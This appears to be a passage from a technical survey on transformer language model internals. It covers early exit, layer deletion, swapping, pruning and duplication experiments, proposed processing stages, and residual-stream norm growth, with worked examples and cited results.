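| gpt-oss-20b | 7.26 | 4.48 |

Llama 2 7B could skip about one and a half of its 32 layers per token on MMLU, while Llama 3 8B could skip almost none. Wei and colleagues think better training leaves fewer redundant layers. In Pythia 12B, the middle layers became less similar to the final output as training went on. In a Qwen3 model, instruction tuning also caused the layers to match the final output later in the network.

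Shen and Zou were much more optimistic about Llama 3.2 1B. They estimated that more than half of the tokens could stop early, for a theoretical speedup of 3.3 times on GSM8K with a 6% drop in accuracy. Their test differed in that it used an additional trained exit layer to decode each layer and required only the top word to match. The gap between the two studies resembles the gap between the logit lens and the tuned lens, in that much of the answer may be present before the model's own final step can decode it.

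Once a token meets the exit test, River-LLM still sends it through the remaining layers, but uses copies of them stored at 4-bit precision. These copies also produce the missing keys and values. This made generation 1.53 to 2.16 times as fast. It shows that many tokens need less precision in the later layers, but not that they can skip those layers.

Very large models may still have more room for early exit. Wei and colleagues scored models by combining the similarity between each layer's output and the final one with the share of layers left to skip. Models with more than 20 billion parameters tended to score higher. However, the score is a poor predictor of how much a model can skip. Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 8B have almost the same score, 0.52 and 0.51, but on MMLU Llama could skip 47 times as much as Qwen.

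## What happens when a transformer's layers are deleted, swapped or repeated?

Early exit removes only the last layers, but researchers have also deleted, reordered and repeated layers in the middle of trained transformers, usually without further training, to find out how much each layer depends on the ones before it. Similar changes did little harm to ResNets.

Write $L_l(h) = h + f_l(h)$ for everything that layer $l$ does to the stream, including the addition. The table applies the main interventions to two layers that act on a single number, with $h = 1$, $f_1(h) = 0.1h$ and $f_2(h) = 0.2$:

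| Intervention | Computation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | $L_2(L_1(h))$ | 1.30 |
| Skip layer 1 | $L_2(h)$ | 1.20 |
| Swap the layers | $L_1(L_2(h))$ | 1.32 |
| Run both in parallel and average | $h + \frac{1}{2}\big(f_1(h) + f_2(h)\big)$ | 1.15 |
| Replace layer 2 with a copy of layer 1 | $L_1(L_1(h))$ | 1.21 |
| Run the pair twice | $L_2(L_1(L_2(L_1(h))))$ | 1.63 |

Reversing or shuffling the order of several layers extends the swap to a longer span. When $M$ layers run in parallel, each receives the same input $h$, and their combined output is $h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_l f_l(h)$.

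In the example, skipping layer 1 changes the result by 0.1, but swapping the layers changes it by only 0.02. A skip removes a whole update. A swap keeps both updates and changes only how each affects the other, which for small updates alters the result by about

$$f_1'(h)\,f_2(h) - f_2'(h)\,f_1(h)$$

If the layers' derivatives are also small, swapping the layers changes the output by much less than either update does. A harmless swap may therefore mean only that neither layer depends much on the other's output, and it doesn't show that the two do the same job.

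### Deleting and swapping single layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, which had 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Separately, they swapped each pair of adjacent layers. They compared each altered model's predictions with the original's on a million tokens of varied text, measuring the KL divergence and how often the most likely next word stayed the same.

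The models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. The first layer was the clear exception, since deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model and left the predictions spread over many words. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding, so without it all later layers receive input unlike their training input. Swapping the last two layers was about as harmful in some models, but GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

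In the middle of the network, swaps did less harm than deletions, as the algebra above suggests for small updates. Lad and colleagues also examined what a moved layer adds to the stream. In the first half of Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, an MLP moved one position earlier produced output more like that of the MLP it replaced than its own usual output. In the second half, moved MLPs still produced their usual output, which had little in common with their neighbours'.

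The result for the first half is better evidence for iterative refinement than the mild effect of the swap. It suggests that the output of these MLPs depends on the current state of the residual stream as well as on their weights. The second half looks more specialized, and Lad and colleagues use this contrast in their proposal that processing happens in four stages.

### Rearranging the middle of Llama 2

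Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test in *Transformer Layers as Painters* by changing many layers at once. They left the first and last layers alone and rearranged a span in the middle, which they widened step by step. They mainly used Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, an older model with 24. For Llama 2, they rescaled the scores on each test so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the intact model's score, then took the median over five tests.

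For a span of a given width, running the layers in parallel three times did the least damage. Random order, reverse order, a single parallel pass and skipping the span did progressively more. Filling the span with copies of the model's centre layer did by far the most damage and quickly reduced performance to the level of guessing.

Even reversing the layers does less harm than removing them, so a layer can contribute something useful when its input comes from the wrong layer. Order still matters, because random order did better than reverse order. A random order keeps about half of all pairs of layers in their original sequence, while a reversal keeps none. Reordering hurt Pythia 6.9B more than it hurt Llama 2 or Mistral 7B.

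Repeating one layer throughout the span was worse than skipping the span, probably because the repeated layer's updates accumulate in similar directions, as in the ResNets that repeated a single block. Sun and colleagues found that the repeated layer made the stream drift away from its usual directions, and that the stream's variance exploded in the last two layers. They concluded that the middle layers share a representation but perform different functions on it.

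The success of repeated parallel passes has two possible explanations. Sun and colleagues suggest that some layers contribute only after others have supplied the right input, so a second pass lets them respond. Repeated passes may instead help because averaging divides the sum of the updates by the number of layers, and further passes restore its size. This fits their finding that the best number of passes grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the span. Adding the full sum of the updates in one pass, instead of the average, would help decide between the two explanations. If that works as well as several passes, the size of the update was the main problem.

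The harm also depended on the task. Scores on ARC, a set of science exam questions, and on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell fastest under most interventions. Scores on tests of everyday plausibility, such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande, fell less. In one GSM8K problem, Llama 2 with a few of its layers run in parallel set up the right calculations but made arithmetic errors, giving 3 × 16.50 as 50.50 and 3 × 42 as 142. Sun and colleagues infer that some reasoning within a single forward pass depends on the order of the layers.

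### Pruning whole blocks of layers

If a model can do without some of its layers, removing them permanently makes it smaller and faster. Pruning methods usually look for layers that barely change the residual stream. *CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) reports that the 2024 method ShortGPT scores each layer by the cosine similarity between its input and output, and could remove up to a quarter of the layers in some models with surprisingly little loss.

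Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, used a closely related measure for blocks of $n$ layers:

$$d(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+n}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+n}\|}\right)$$

This angular distance is 0 for vectors in the same direction, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 1 for opposite ones. A cosine similarity of 0.98 gives a distance of about 0.06. The procedure is:

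1. Choose how many layers to remove.
2. Measure the distance across every block of that length, using the last token of many sample texts.
3. Delete the block with the smallest distance and connect the layers on either side.
4. Optionally, fine-tune the model briefly on ordinary web text to repair the join, a step the paper calls healing.

The smallest distances were usually in the deeper part of the network, except at the very last layer. Accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat as more layers went, then dropped abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With healing, the drop came at these points:

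| Model | Share of layers removed at the drop (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 family | 45–55 |
| Mistral 7B | 35 |
| Phi-2 | 25 |
| Qwen family | 20 |

Llama 2 70B could lose about 40 of its 80 layers. When the pruned model was healed with a small amount of fine-tuning, removing the deepest layers except the last worked almost as well as choosing which block to remove by the distance between its input and output.

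In healed models, by contrast, the loss on ordinary text rose slowly and steadily, with no jump where MMLU accuracy collapsed. A model can evidently still predict typical web text well when it can no longer answer multiple-choice exam questions correctly. GSM8K and HellaSwag scores fell with any amount of pruning. Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers store knowledge and that deeper ones matter more for computations such as mathematical reasoning.

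Other results complicate this division. Kim and colleagues, cited by Sun and colleagues, found that pruned models did worse on factual questions and long responses, even after retraining. Sun and colleagues also found that fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on ARC improved its performance when they had skipped fewer than 30% of its layers, but worsened it when they had skipped more.

### How the scoring changes the result

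A multiple-choice test such as MMLU can be scored by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the options, without having it write an answer. To see what difference this makes, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and scored MMLU from both probabilities and written answers.

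With probability scoring, almost all the damage came from removing the earliest layers. When the same models had to write their answers to the same questions, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops in performance. A layer's apparent importance therefore depends partly on the scoring method.

Song and colleagues then compared tasks:

| Task | Scoring | Effect of removing layers |
|---|---|---|
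| Retrieving a stored key–value pair, Llama 3.1 8B | Probabilities | Down by up to 80 points in the first few layers, almost no change later |
| HellaSwag, Llama 3.1 8B | Probabilities | Down by up to 30 points in early layers, negligible later |
| MathQA, Llama 3.1 8B | Probabilities | Down by up to 6 points, in early and middle layers |
| GSM8K, Qwen3 8B | Written answers | Down by more than 50 points at the worst layers |

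They conclude that shallow layers hold most knowledge and retrieval ability, while reasoning relies on deeper ones. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the task from the effect of how it was scored. The drop in scores differs greatly between the two mathematics tests, and only GSM8K required written solutions. The tests also differ in difficulty, so scoring alone may not explain the gap.

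The sensitive layers also vary in depth. The layers that mattered most for Qwen3 8B on GSM8K included 6, 23 and 35. Layer 35 is the last of the model's 36 layers, which are numbered from 0, and the last layer is fragile in many models whatever the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, the worst GSM8K losses came from removing shallow and middle layers. These results support the claim that removing layers at many depths hurts performance on reasoning tests, but not the claim that reasoning happens specifically in the deep layers.

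The findings on HellaSwag also conflict. Song and colleagues found that removing a middle or late layer had hardly any effect, while Gromov and colleagues found that any pruning hurt performance. Differences in the models and the number of layers removed may explain this.

### Running some layers twice

Some developers have extended models by duplicating layers. Ng (2026), in *LLM Neuroanatomy*, describes how a model called RYS-XLarge topped Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models in mid-2024 without a change to any weight. Panuganti builds on this work and proposes that models contain "reasoning circuits", blocks of three to five layers that improve reasoning when they run twice. To test the effect of model size, Panuganti duplicated a block in each of six models and gave them 250 questions:

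| Model | Before (%) | After (%) | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 40.0 | 42.4 | +6 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 16.4 | 26.4 | +25 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 60.4 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.2 | 54.0 | +12 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.8 | 47.2 | −14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.4 | 48.8 | −4 |

Panuganti concludes that duplicating layers helps models of up to 3 billion parameters and harms those of 7 billion or more. Most of the changes in score are too small to support such a rule. The scoring method was also crude. It checked whether the generated text contained the expected answer, and it gave the 1.5B Qwen model a score ten points higher than the 7B one.

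Small tests can make duplication look much better than it is. On a short reasoning test, duplicating the best block of layers raised Mistral 7B's score from 29.4% to 70.6%, which matches 5 and 12 correct answers out of 17. Mistral lost accuracy on the larger test, so the short one is a poor guide to reasoning in general.

Wider searches found that simply repeating layers usually lowers accuracy. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports running each possible span of layers in Gemma 2 2B three times. Every resulting version scored below the unmodified model's 68.75% on WinoGrande. *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) found that running seven middle layers of Qwen3 8B twice lowered its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 76.3% to 54.0%.

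One remedy is to take smaller steps. Let $g$ be the whole block that repeats. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, ran it $K$ times but added only $1/K$ of its update each time:

$$h \leftarrow h + \frac{1}{K}\big(g(h) - h\big)$$

With the two layers from the first table as the block and $K = 2$, the result is 1.3075, close to the normal 1.30, while plain repetition gives 1.63. The layers after the block therefore receive roughly their usual input.

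The paper's preferred version also mixes in the block's normal output. It raised Qwen3 4B Instruct's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by 2.64 percentage points. In Qwen3 1.7B Base, small steps over a block of four middle layers raised the average of 16 tests by 0.55 points, but six layers lowered it by 0.82 and all 28 lowered it by 27.73.

Lizhang Chen and colleagues justify the method by treating layers as steps along a continuous path, which smaller steps should follow more accurately. However, training fits the layers to full steps, so following the path more accurately need not give a better answer. In a small network they built as an illustration, the error was 0.015 without repetition, and repetition raised it to 2.88 with two full steps and 0.36 with two half steps.

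Sukthanker and Cameron tested this kind of damped repetition more strictly. In Qwen3 8B, the best version they found raised GSM8K accuracy from 89.4% to 91.4% and MATH-500 accuracy from 76.0% to 76.6%, using 25% more computation. Neither gain was statistically significant. Unmodified Qwen3 14B took about 1.3 times as long as the modified 8B model and scored 80.2% on MATH-500.

They also compared models that received the same training with and without repeated layers. After a short fine-tune, plain repetition raised a 0.8B model's average score on the two tests from 44.2% to 48.3%. It made no significant difference to the 4B or 9B models. The benefit to a small model agrees with Panuganti's rule, and this evidence is much stronger because the 0.8B result held in all four training runs.

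Whether repetition helps may also depend on how a model reached its depth. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) compares ordinary models with ones that gained layers during training. Repeating four middle layers as much as doubled the grown models' accuracy on a word-copying task, although these models had never been trained with repetition. Ordinary models rarely benefited. Even in grown models, two repetitions were usually best, and more than two often reduced accuracy.

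Repeating only part of a layer may have different effects from repeating the whole layer. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, report that duplicating only the attention sublayers at the start of a model often improves performance. But Sukthanker and Cameron found that repeating blocks of whole layers near the start of Qwen3 8B destroyed the model's performance, even with damping.

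Measures of confidence can be misleading when layers are repeated. Lad and colleagues found that repeating layers in the second half of a model concentrated its predictions on fewer words, which does not necessarily make them more accurate. Sukthanker and Cameron found a repeated block that lowered the perplexity of Qwen3 1.7B by 17.1%, but the original model was overconfident, and making its probabilities more even lowered perplexity by 27.4% without repeating any layers. After they corrected the confidence of both versions, the perplexity of the one with repeated layers was 12.2% worse. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 59.2%, against 68.2% for the original.

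### Why do models survive the damage?

The simplest explanation, which Gromov and colleagues give, is that most layers' updates are small, so deleting one barely changes the next layer's input. One could test this by keeping a layer and adding a random vector of the same length as its update. If this does about as much damage as deleting the layer, the update's length is enough to explain the result. If deletion does far more damage, the update carries something specific that the model needs. The layers of Qwen3 8B whose removal ruins GSM8K scores would be good ones to test first.

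Another possibility is that later layers compensate for the deleted one, which is called self-repair or the Hydra effect. Suppose a layer directly adds 2 to the logit of the right word, but deleting it lowers that logit by only 0.5. The later layers must then have added 1.5 more than usual.

Researchers can measure self-repair by recording every later update in the intact model and adding these recorded updates to the stream after the deletion. The later layers then cannot respond to the missing update, so the final stream equals the original minus that update. If this does more damage than an ordinary deletion, the later layers were compensating in the ordinary case. Researchers must also keep the scale of the final normalization fixed, because removing an update can shorten the stream, and normalization then enlarges all the other contributions. This looks like repair even though no layer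 has responded.

Lad and colleagues attribute the robustness they found partly to many shallow sub-networks working in parallel, which is the ensemble view. Testing whether later layers respond to a missing update could help check this explanation, because they should respond only if they refine an estimate.

Word-by-word measures may also underestimate the damage. If a damaged model picks the same word as the original 95% of the time and the disagreements are independent, the chance that it matches the original on all of the next 20 words is 36%, and on all of the next 100 words 0.6%. Many of the changes will be harmless, such as a synonym, but a single wrong digit can ruin a calculation. Letting the damaged model write complete answers, as Song and colleagues did with MMLU, tests for this.

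Long answers and difficult ones need separate tests. Copying a long passage requires many words but little computation per word, while an arithmetic problem can require several steps before a one-word answer. If deleting a layer mainly harms copying, small errors are accumulating over the text. If it mainly harms arithmetic, the deleted layer was probably part of a chain of computations within a single forward pass.

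## Do language models work through distinct stages from first layer to last?

Deleting the first layer of a language model ruins its predictions, while deleting one in the middle usually does little harm. One explanation is that different groups of layers perform different functions. An early search for such groups used BERT, an older model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides.

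### The pipeline in BERT

Traditional language software analysed text in a fixed order: each word's part of speech, the grammar, who did what to whom, and then which expressions refer to the same thing, such as a name and a later "she". Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, found roughly this order in BERT's layers.

They kept BERT's weights fixed and trained small classifiers, called probes, to do eight such tasks from its internal vectors. The probe for layer $\ell$ could use that layer and all earlier ones. If $S_\ell$ is its score, layer $\ell$ adds $\Delta_\ell = S_\ell - S_{\ell-1}$, and the "expected layer" of a task is

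$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

If the score rises by 6 points at layer 1 and by 2 points at layer 5, the expected layer is $(1 \cdot 6 + 5 \cdot 2)/8 = 2$. By this measure, parts of speech came first, then grammatical structure, semantic roles and matching references. The 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT showed the same order at similar relative depths.

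The order held only on average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a city, then as a sports team after labelling it as the thing that got "smoked". A later step in the pipeline had therefore corrected an earlier one. Information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over nearly all of them.

Later work weakened the finding further. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, showed that the expected layer depends on how far apart the relevant words are. At any one distance, BERT resolved grammatical dependencies in lower layers than names, but a test set with long dependencies and short names reverses the order. By varying the distances, they could obtain 196 different rankings of seven tasks. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover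 a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the original probes and found no conclusive support for a pipeline. They suggest that layer depth may not be the best way to explain BERT.

### Four proposed stages

For models that predict the next token, the best-known proposal comes from Lad and colleagues. They compared 16 models from five families and proposed four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Signature |
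|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Great damage from deletion or swapping, strong attention to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of meaning from context | Probes for meaning improve, but next-token predictions hardly do |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn these features into candidates for the next token | Prediction neurons appear and the candidates narrow |
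| Residual sharpening | Remove unlikely candidates | Suppression neurons become more common and MLP outputs grow |

To find the first stage, they measured how much attention each token gives to the tokens just before it. The share going to the previous five tokens was highest in early layers and fell with depth. They also wrote sequences of 16 tokens in which the last four form one word, such as "refurbishments". In Pythia 2.8B, one attention head (one of several attention computations that run in parallel in a layer) carried information from the word's earlier tokens to its last one. It did not do this when the last four tokens were unrelated.

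To study the feature engineering stage, they trained probes to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". The probes were most accurate near the middle of the network. The logit lens still gave a wide spread of possible next tokens there, so the model seemed to represent the word's meaning before using it to predict the next token.

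The last two stages depend mainly on individual neurons in the MLPs. Each neuron adds a fixed vector $w_{\text{out}}$, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. The product $W_U w_{\text{out}}$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, gives the neuron's direct effect on each token's logit. A prediction neuron strongly raises the logits of a few tokens, and a suppression neuron strongly lowers the logits of a few.

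Lad and colleagues identified both types by how these effects are distributed across tokens. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the logits of 100 tokens out of 10,000 and doesn't change the rest. The kurtosis, which measures how much extreme values dominate, is 98, compared with 3 for a bell curve. The skew, which shows which side the extremes are on, is 9.8. A neuron that subtracts 1 instead has the same kurtosis but a skew of −9.8.

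Prediction neurons began to appear around the middle of the network and were most common at about 85% of its depth. They became rarer in the last tenth, where suppression neurons outnumbered them.

The term "ensembling" comes from an experiment in which Lad and colleagues trained probes on 32 prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL to tell whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on groups of prediction neurons did better than probes on any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model's top prediction.

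### One name through all four stages

Suppose a model is completing "Peter Jackson directed The Lord of the". In the first stage, attention at "Jackson" brings in information from "Peter", which distinguishes the director from Michael or Jesse Jackson. The next layers add features such as "film director" to the vector at "Jackson", and attention carries some of this information to the final "the". There, prediction neurons raise the logit of "Rings", and perhaps of "Flies", because *Lord of the Flies* is another well-known title. In the last stage, suppression neurons lower the logit of "Flies".

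Only the first step of this example rests on a measurement; the other steps are predictions of the hypothesis. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) calculated from GPT-2's weights which earlier tokens "Jackson" matches best. In one head of the first layer, "Peter" came first, followed by "Jesse" and "Michael". The model must also predict a next word at every position, so the vector at "Jackson" has to encode a guess about the following word as well as facts about the director.

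### How early layers assemble words

Of the four stages, detokenization has the strongest independent support. Kamoda and colleagues split the attention scores in GPT-2's first layer into six terms. Apart from scaling, two of them are

$$e_i W e_j^\top \quad \text{and} \quad p_i W p_j^\top$$

where $e$ is a token's embedding, $p$ is the vector for its position and $W$ comes from the head's weights. In some heads, the first term is large for tokens that belong together, such as "Liber" and "tarian". The second favours nearby tokens, whatever they are. Together they direct attention to tokens that are both related and close.

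Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested what the parts of a layer actually do, whereas weights show only what a head could do. They split words that are normally a single token into two fragments. Near the end of the network, they compared the vector at the second fragment with the vector of the unsplit word. For "po" + "or" the cosine similarity was 0.91, so the model had recovered "poor". For "err" + "or" it was only 0.48.

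Next, they copied the output of one sublayer from a successful run into a failed one and measured how far the failed run moved towards the successful word. In Llama 2 7B, copying the attention output of layer 1 (counting from 0) closed 53% of the gap between the runs. In ordinary phrases that share a last word, such as "the cat" and "a cat", copying it closed only 6%, so the effect is largely specific to split words.

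Pairs with the same first fragment, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", gave the opposite result. Copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, and copying the MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in the earlier fragment, and the MLP combines it with the current one. Busigin and Pinter found these two steps in all twelve models they tested. Their method needs an unsplit version of each word for comparison, so it leaves out rare words and names that are always split into several tokens.

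These results also raise doubts about one of the signatures. Deleting layer 0 does the most damage, but in Llama 2 7B fragments mainly come together in layer 1. Sensitivity to deletion may therefore reflect how much preparation the input needs before other layers can use it. *Is One Layer Enough?* offers some support from transformers that make predictions about tabular data. Most of them depend heavily on their first layer, but removing early layers does less harm to two that encode their inputs more elaborately beforehand.

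### What the middle layers are good for

Many applications use a model's vectors instead of its text output, for example to classify documents or group similar ones. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested the vectors from every layer on 32 such tasks. In nearly every task, some middle layer did better than the last one, by an average of 2 to 16 percentage points depending on the model. This held for Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which does not use attention.

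*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of reading answers to the same science questions from a model's layers. Probes trained on each layer's vectors did best between 25% and 75% of the depth. With the logit lens, accuracy hardly improved until 40–60% of the depth, then rose sharply. These results fit the idea that the middle layers build features that later layers turn into words, though part of the delay may come from the lens itself.

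Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues explain the strength of the middle layers by compression. In many models, the vector of the first token becomes up to thousands of times longer than the others, and the vectors of a text, taken together, then vary mostly in one direction. In a text of 100 tokens, if the first vector has length 1,000 and the others have length 1, the main direction accounts for at least

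$$\frac{1{,}000^2}{1{,}000^2 + 99} \approx 99.99\%$$

of the total squared length. But this figure would be just as high if the other 99 vectors were completely different from one another, so it says little about how the model represents the rest of the text. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found no consistent compression in the models they studied, yet probes still did best on their middle layers. Compression therefore doesn't seem necessary for the effect.

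Intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which a set of vectors varies, shows the opposite pattern. *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) describes work by Emily Cheng and others in which this dimension peaks in the middle layers, where probes also recover grammar and meaning more easily.

### Where the boundaries fall

Researchers disagree about how many stages there are. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose three: broad mixing of information between tokens in the first 20% of the depth, compression up to 85%, and refinement after that. Their middle phase covers all of the feature engineering stage and much of the prediction ensembling stage. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) also proposes three stages, but divides its middle "reasoning layers" into active and redundant ones.

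Some boundaries are sharp. In Pythia 410M, the first token's vector becomes very long at layer 5, whatever the text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also removed the first MLP's contribution to that token in Llama 3 8B. The compression disappeared, and so did the attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token and thereby add almost nothing to the stream. This experiment shows what causes the compression and the sinks, but it doesn't show what the middle layers compute.

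Lad and colleagues call the boundaries between their stages approximate and say that several stages can overlap in one layer. In Llama-2-7B, for example, the first of the two MLPs that promote the ending "-ing" is only a fifth of the way through the network, long before prediction neurons become common.

The relative depth of the stages also varies. Busigin and Pinter found that word assembly takes one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, and five to ten layers in models that learn a separate vector for each position. Longer words also take more layers. In Llama 2 7B, the stream closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for words split into two fragments, but not until layer 6 for words split into six.

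### Do the signatures identify functions?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, object that attention to nearby tokens may decline because later layers are collecting information from farther away or from a broader set of tokens. Suppose three heads process a text of 100 tokens. The first spreads its attention evenly, the second attends only to a name 50 tokens back, and the third attends only to the first token. They give 5%, 0% and 0% of their attention to the previous five tokens, although the first two may be gathering context while the third does almost nothing. Csordás and colleagues do find a change near the middle of Llama and Qwen models, but they use other measurements to identify it.

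Early attention can be both broad, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe it, and local, as Lad and colleagues found. Suppose a head reading 1,000 tokens gives 40% of its attention to the last five and spreads the rest evenly. It strongly favours nearby tokens, but its attention still has 79% of the maximum entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. The findings on the last layers are harder to reconcile. In models with rotary encoding, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found many heads in these layers that focus on the current or the previous token, whereas Lad and colleagues found that attention to nearby tokens declines with depth.

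The neuron counts also have problems. The test for prediction neurons uses the unembedding, so it shares the logit lens's weakness in early layers and could miss neurons there that promote certain words. In Llama and Qwen models, a neuron's activation can also be strongly negative, which reverses its effect, so a "suppression" neuron may sometimes promote those same tokens. The "-ing" probes show only that the neurons carry information about the ending. Switching those neurons off and measuring the change in the logits would show how much the model relies on them.

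### Tests on newer designs

Blayney and colleagues looked for stages in looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times. They measured how widely attention spreads at each layer and compared the pattern with the one in ordinary models. In Ouro, a looped model trained from scratch, each pass through the block resembled a pass through a whole Llama model. In a looped model converted from Llama, the layers before and after the loop kept the first and last stages, and the loop repeated the middle ones.

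Ouro also gives some evidence that the stages do more than gradually approach the answer. At the end of a pass, the logit lens can decode a fairly accurate answer from the stream. The decoded answer becomes less accurate in the early layers of the next pass and recovers in later ones. If every layer only improved the current prediction, accuracy should not fall.

Other designs don't follow the usual pattern. Huginn-0125, a looped model that normalizes the residual stream itself at every layer, did not match any known ordinary model. Blayney and colleagues think the normalization prevents the very long vectors that usually mark the stages. The Parcae models, which use a newer transformer design, had different stages from older language models. An ordinary model with the same design also had those stages, so the difference comes from the design, not the looping.

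*Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports a three-part pattern in a model that splits its MLPs into many small networks, or experts, and can use a different number of them at each layer. Expert activity started high and fell quickly in the early layers, rose slowly in the middle and climbed sharply at the end. No one prescribed this pattern. It shows that layers need different amounts of computation, but the link to particular functions again comes from comparison with other studies.

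### Different jobs between groups, similar jobs within them

Both accounts of residual networks allow for stages, because each can describe what happens within a group of layers. Greff and colleagues proposed stages of this kind for image classifiers. In language models, the feature engineering stage looks most like refinement, because the MLPs that Lad and colleagues moved within the first half of the network adapted to their new position. The prediction ensembling stage is closer to the ensemble view, because many neurons add separate evidence for the same token.

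This flexibility makes the hypothesis hard to refute. But if the groups do different things, swapping two layers from different groups should do more damage than swapping two from the same group. The adjacent swaps did little harm even around the proposed boundary at the midpoint, which suggests a gradual transition there. A stricter test would swap layers that are farther apart, and compare swaps within a group to swaps of the same distance across a proposed boundary.

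## Why does the residual stream grow with depth, and what does that do to later layers?

Late layers may tolerate deletion so well because the residual stream usually grows in norm from layer to layer, and an update of a given size changes a long vector proportionally less than a short one. This explanation doesn't assume that the network processes its input in stages.

### Three ways for a sum to grow

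Adding an update $u$ to a stream $h$ changes its squared length to

$$\|h+u\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + 2\,h\cdot u + \|u\|^2$$

The middle term is positive if the update points partly along the stream and zero if the two are perpendicular. Unrelated vectors with thousands of entries are almost perpendicular, so the stream gets shorter only if updates consistently point against it.

Suppose the embedding and every update have length 1. If the updates are uncorrelated, the middle term averages to zero, and the length after $l$ layers is about $\sqrt{1+l}$. If they all point in the same direction, the length is $1+l$. The third possibility is that updates grow in proportion to the stream. If each one lengthens the stream by a factor $g$, the length after $l$ layers is $g^l$. The table applies these laws to the 64th layer, with $g = 1.045$:

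| Updates | Stream before layer 64 | Update of layer 64 | Relative contribution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size, uncorrelated | 8 | 1 | 12.5 |
| Fixed size, aligned | 64 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Proportional, aligned | 16 | 0.72 | 4.5 |
| Proportional, perpendicular | 16 | 4.9 | 30 |

The last two rows have the same growth rate but very different relative contributions, because a perpendicular update must be much longer to lengthen the stream by 4.5%. Exponential growth is the fastest of the three in the long run, but it doesn't weaken late layers, because their updates grow in proportion to the stream. Late layers lose influence only if their updates grow more slowly than the stream.

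*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) uses the square-root law to explain why updates would grow. After $L$ independent updates of length 1, a layer needs an output of length about $\sqrt{L}$ to overwrite what the stream contains. Many papers report the stream's variance, which scales with the square of its length, so the square-root law corresponds to linear growth in variance.

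### What the measurements show

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, ran dozens of prompts through the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. Between layers 5 and 41, the stream's norm grew by about 4.5% per layer, or nearly fivefold in total. At the first position, it instead increased enormously in the early layers and fell near the end. In the smallest GPT-2 models the norm grew faster than exponentially, while in some EleutherAI models it shrank in later layers.

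Each sublayer receives a normalized input, so a longer stream can't directly cause longer updates. Heimersheim and Turner considered two other causes. The weights could be larger in later layers. Alternatively, a property of the stream that normalization preserves, such as the number of features in the vector, could increase with depth and make the updates longer.

To separate them, they gave the MLPs random inputs of the same size at every layer. The outputs still grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 30 and 43, and the attention weights grew at a similar rate. Larger weights therefore seem to explain much of the growth, although no single weight matrix in the MLPs grew at the expected rate, and the random inputs activated about four times as many neurons as real ones. They also found that updates uncorrelated with the stream could not produce the measured growth, so the real updates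 must point partly along it.

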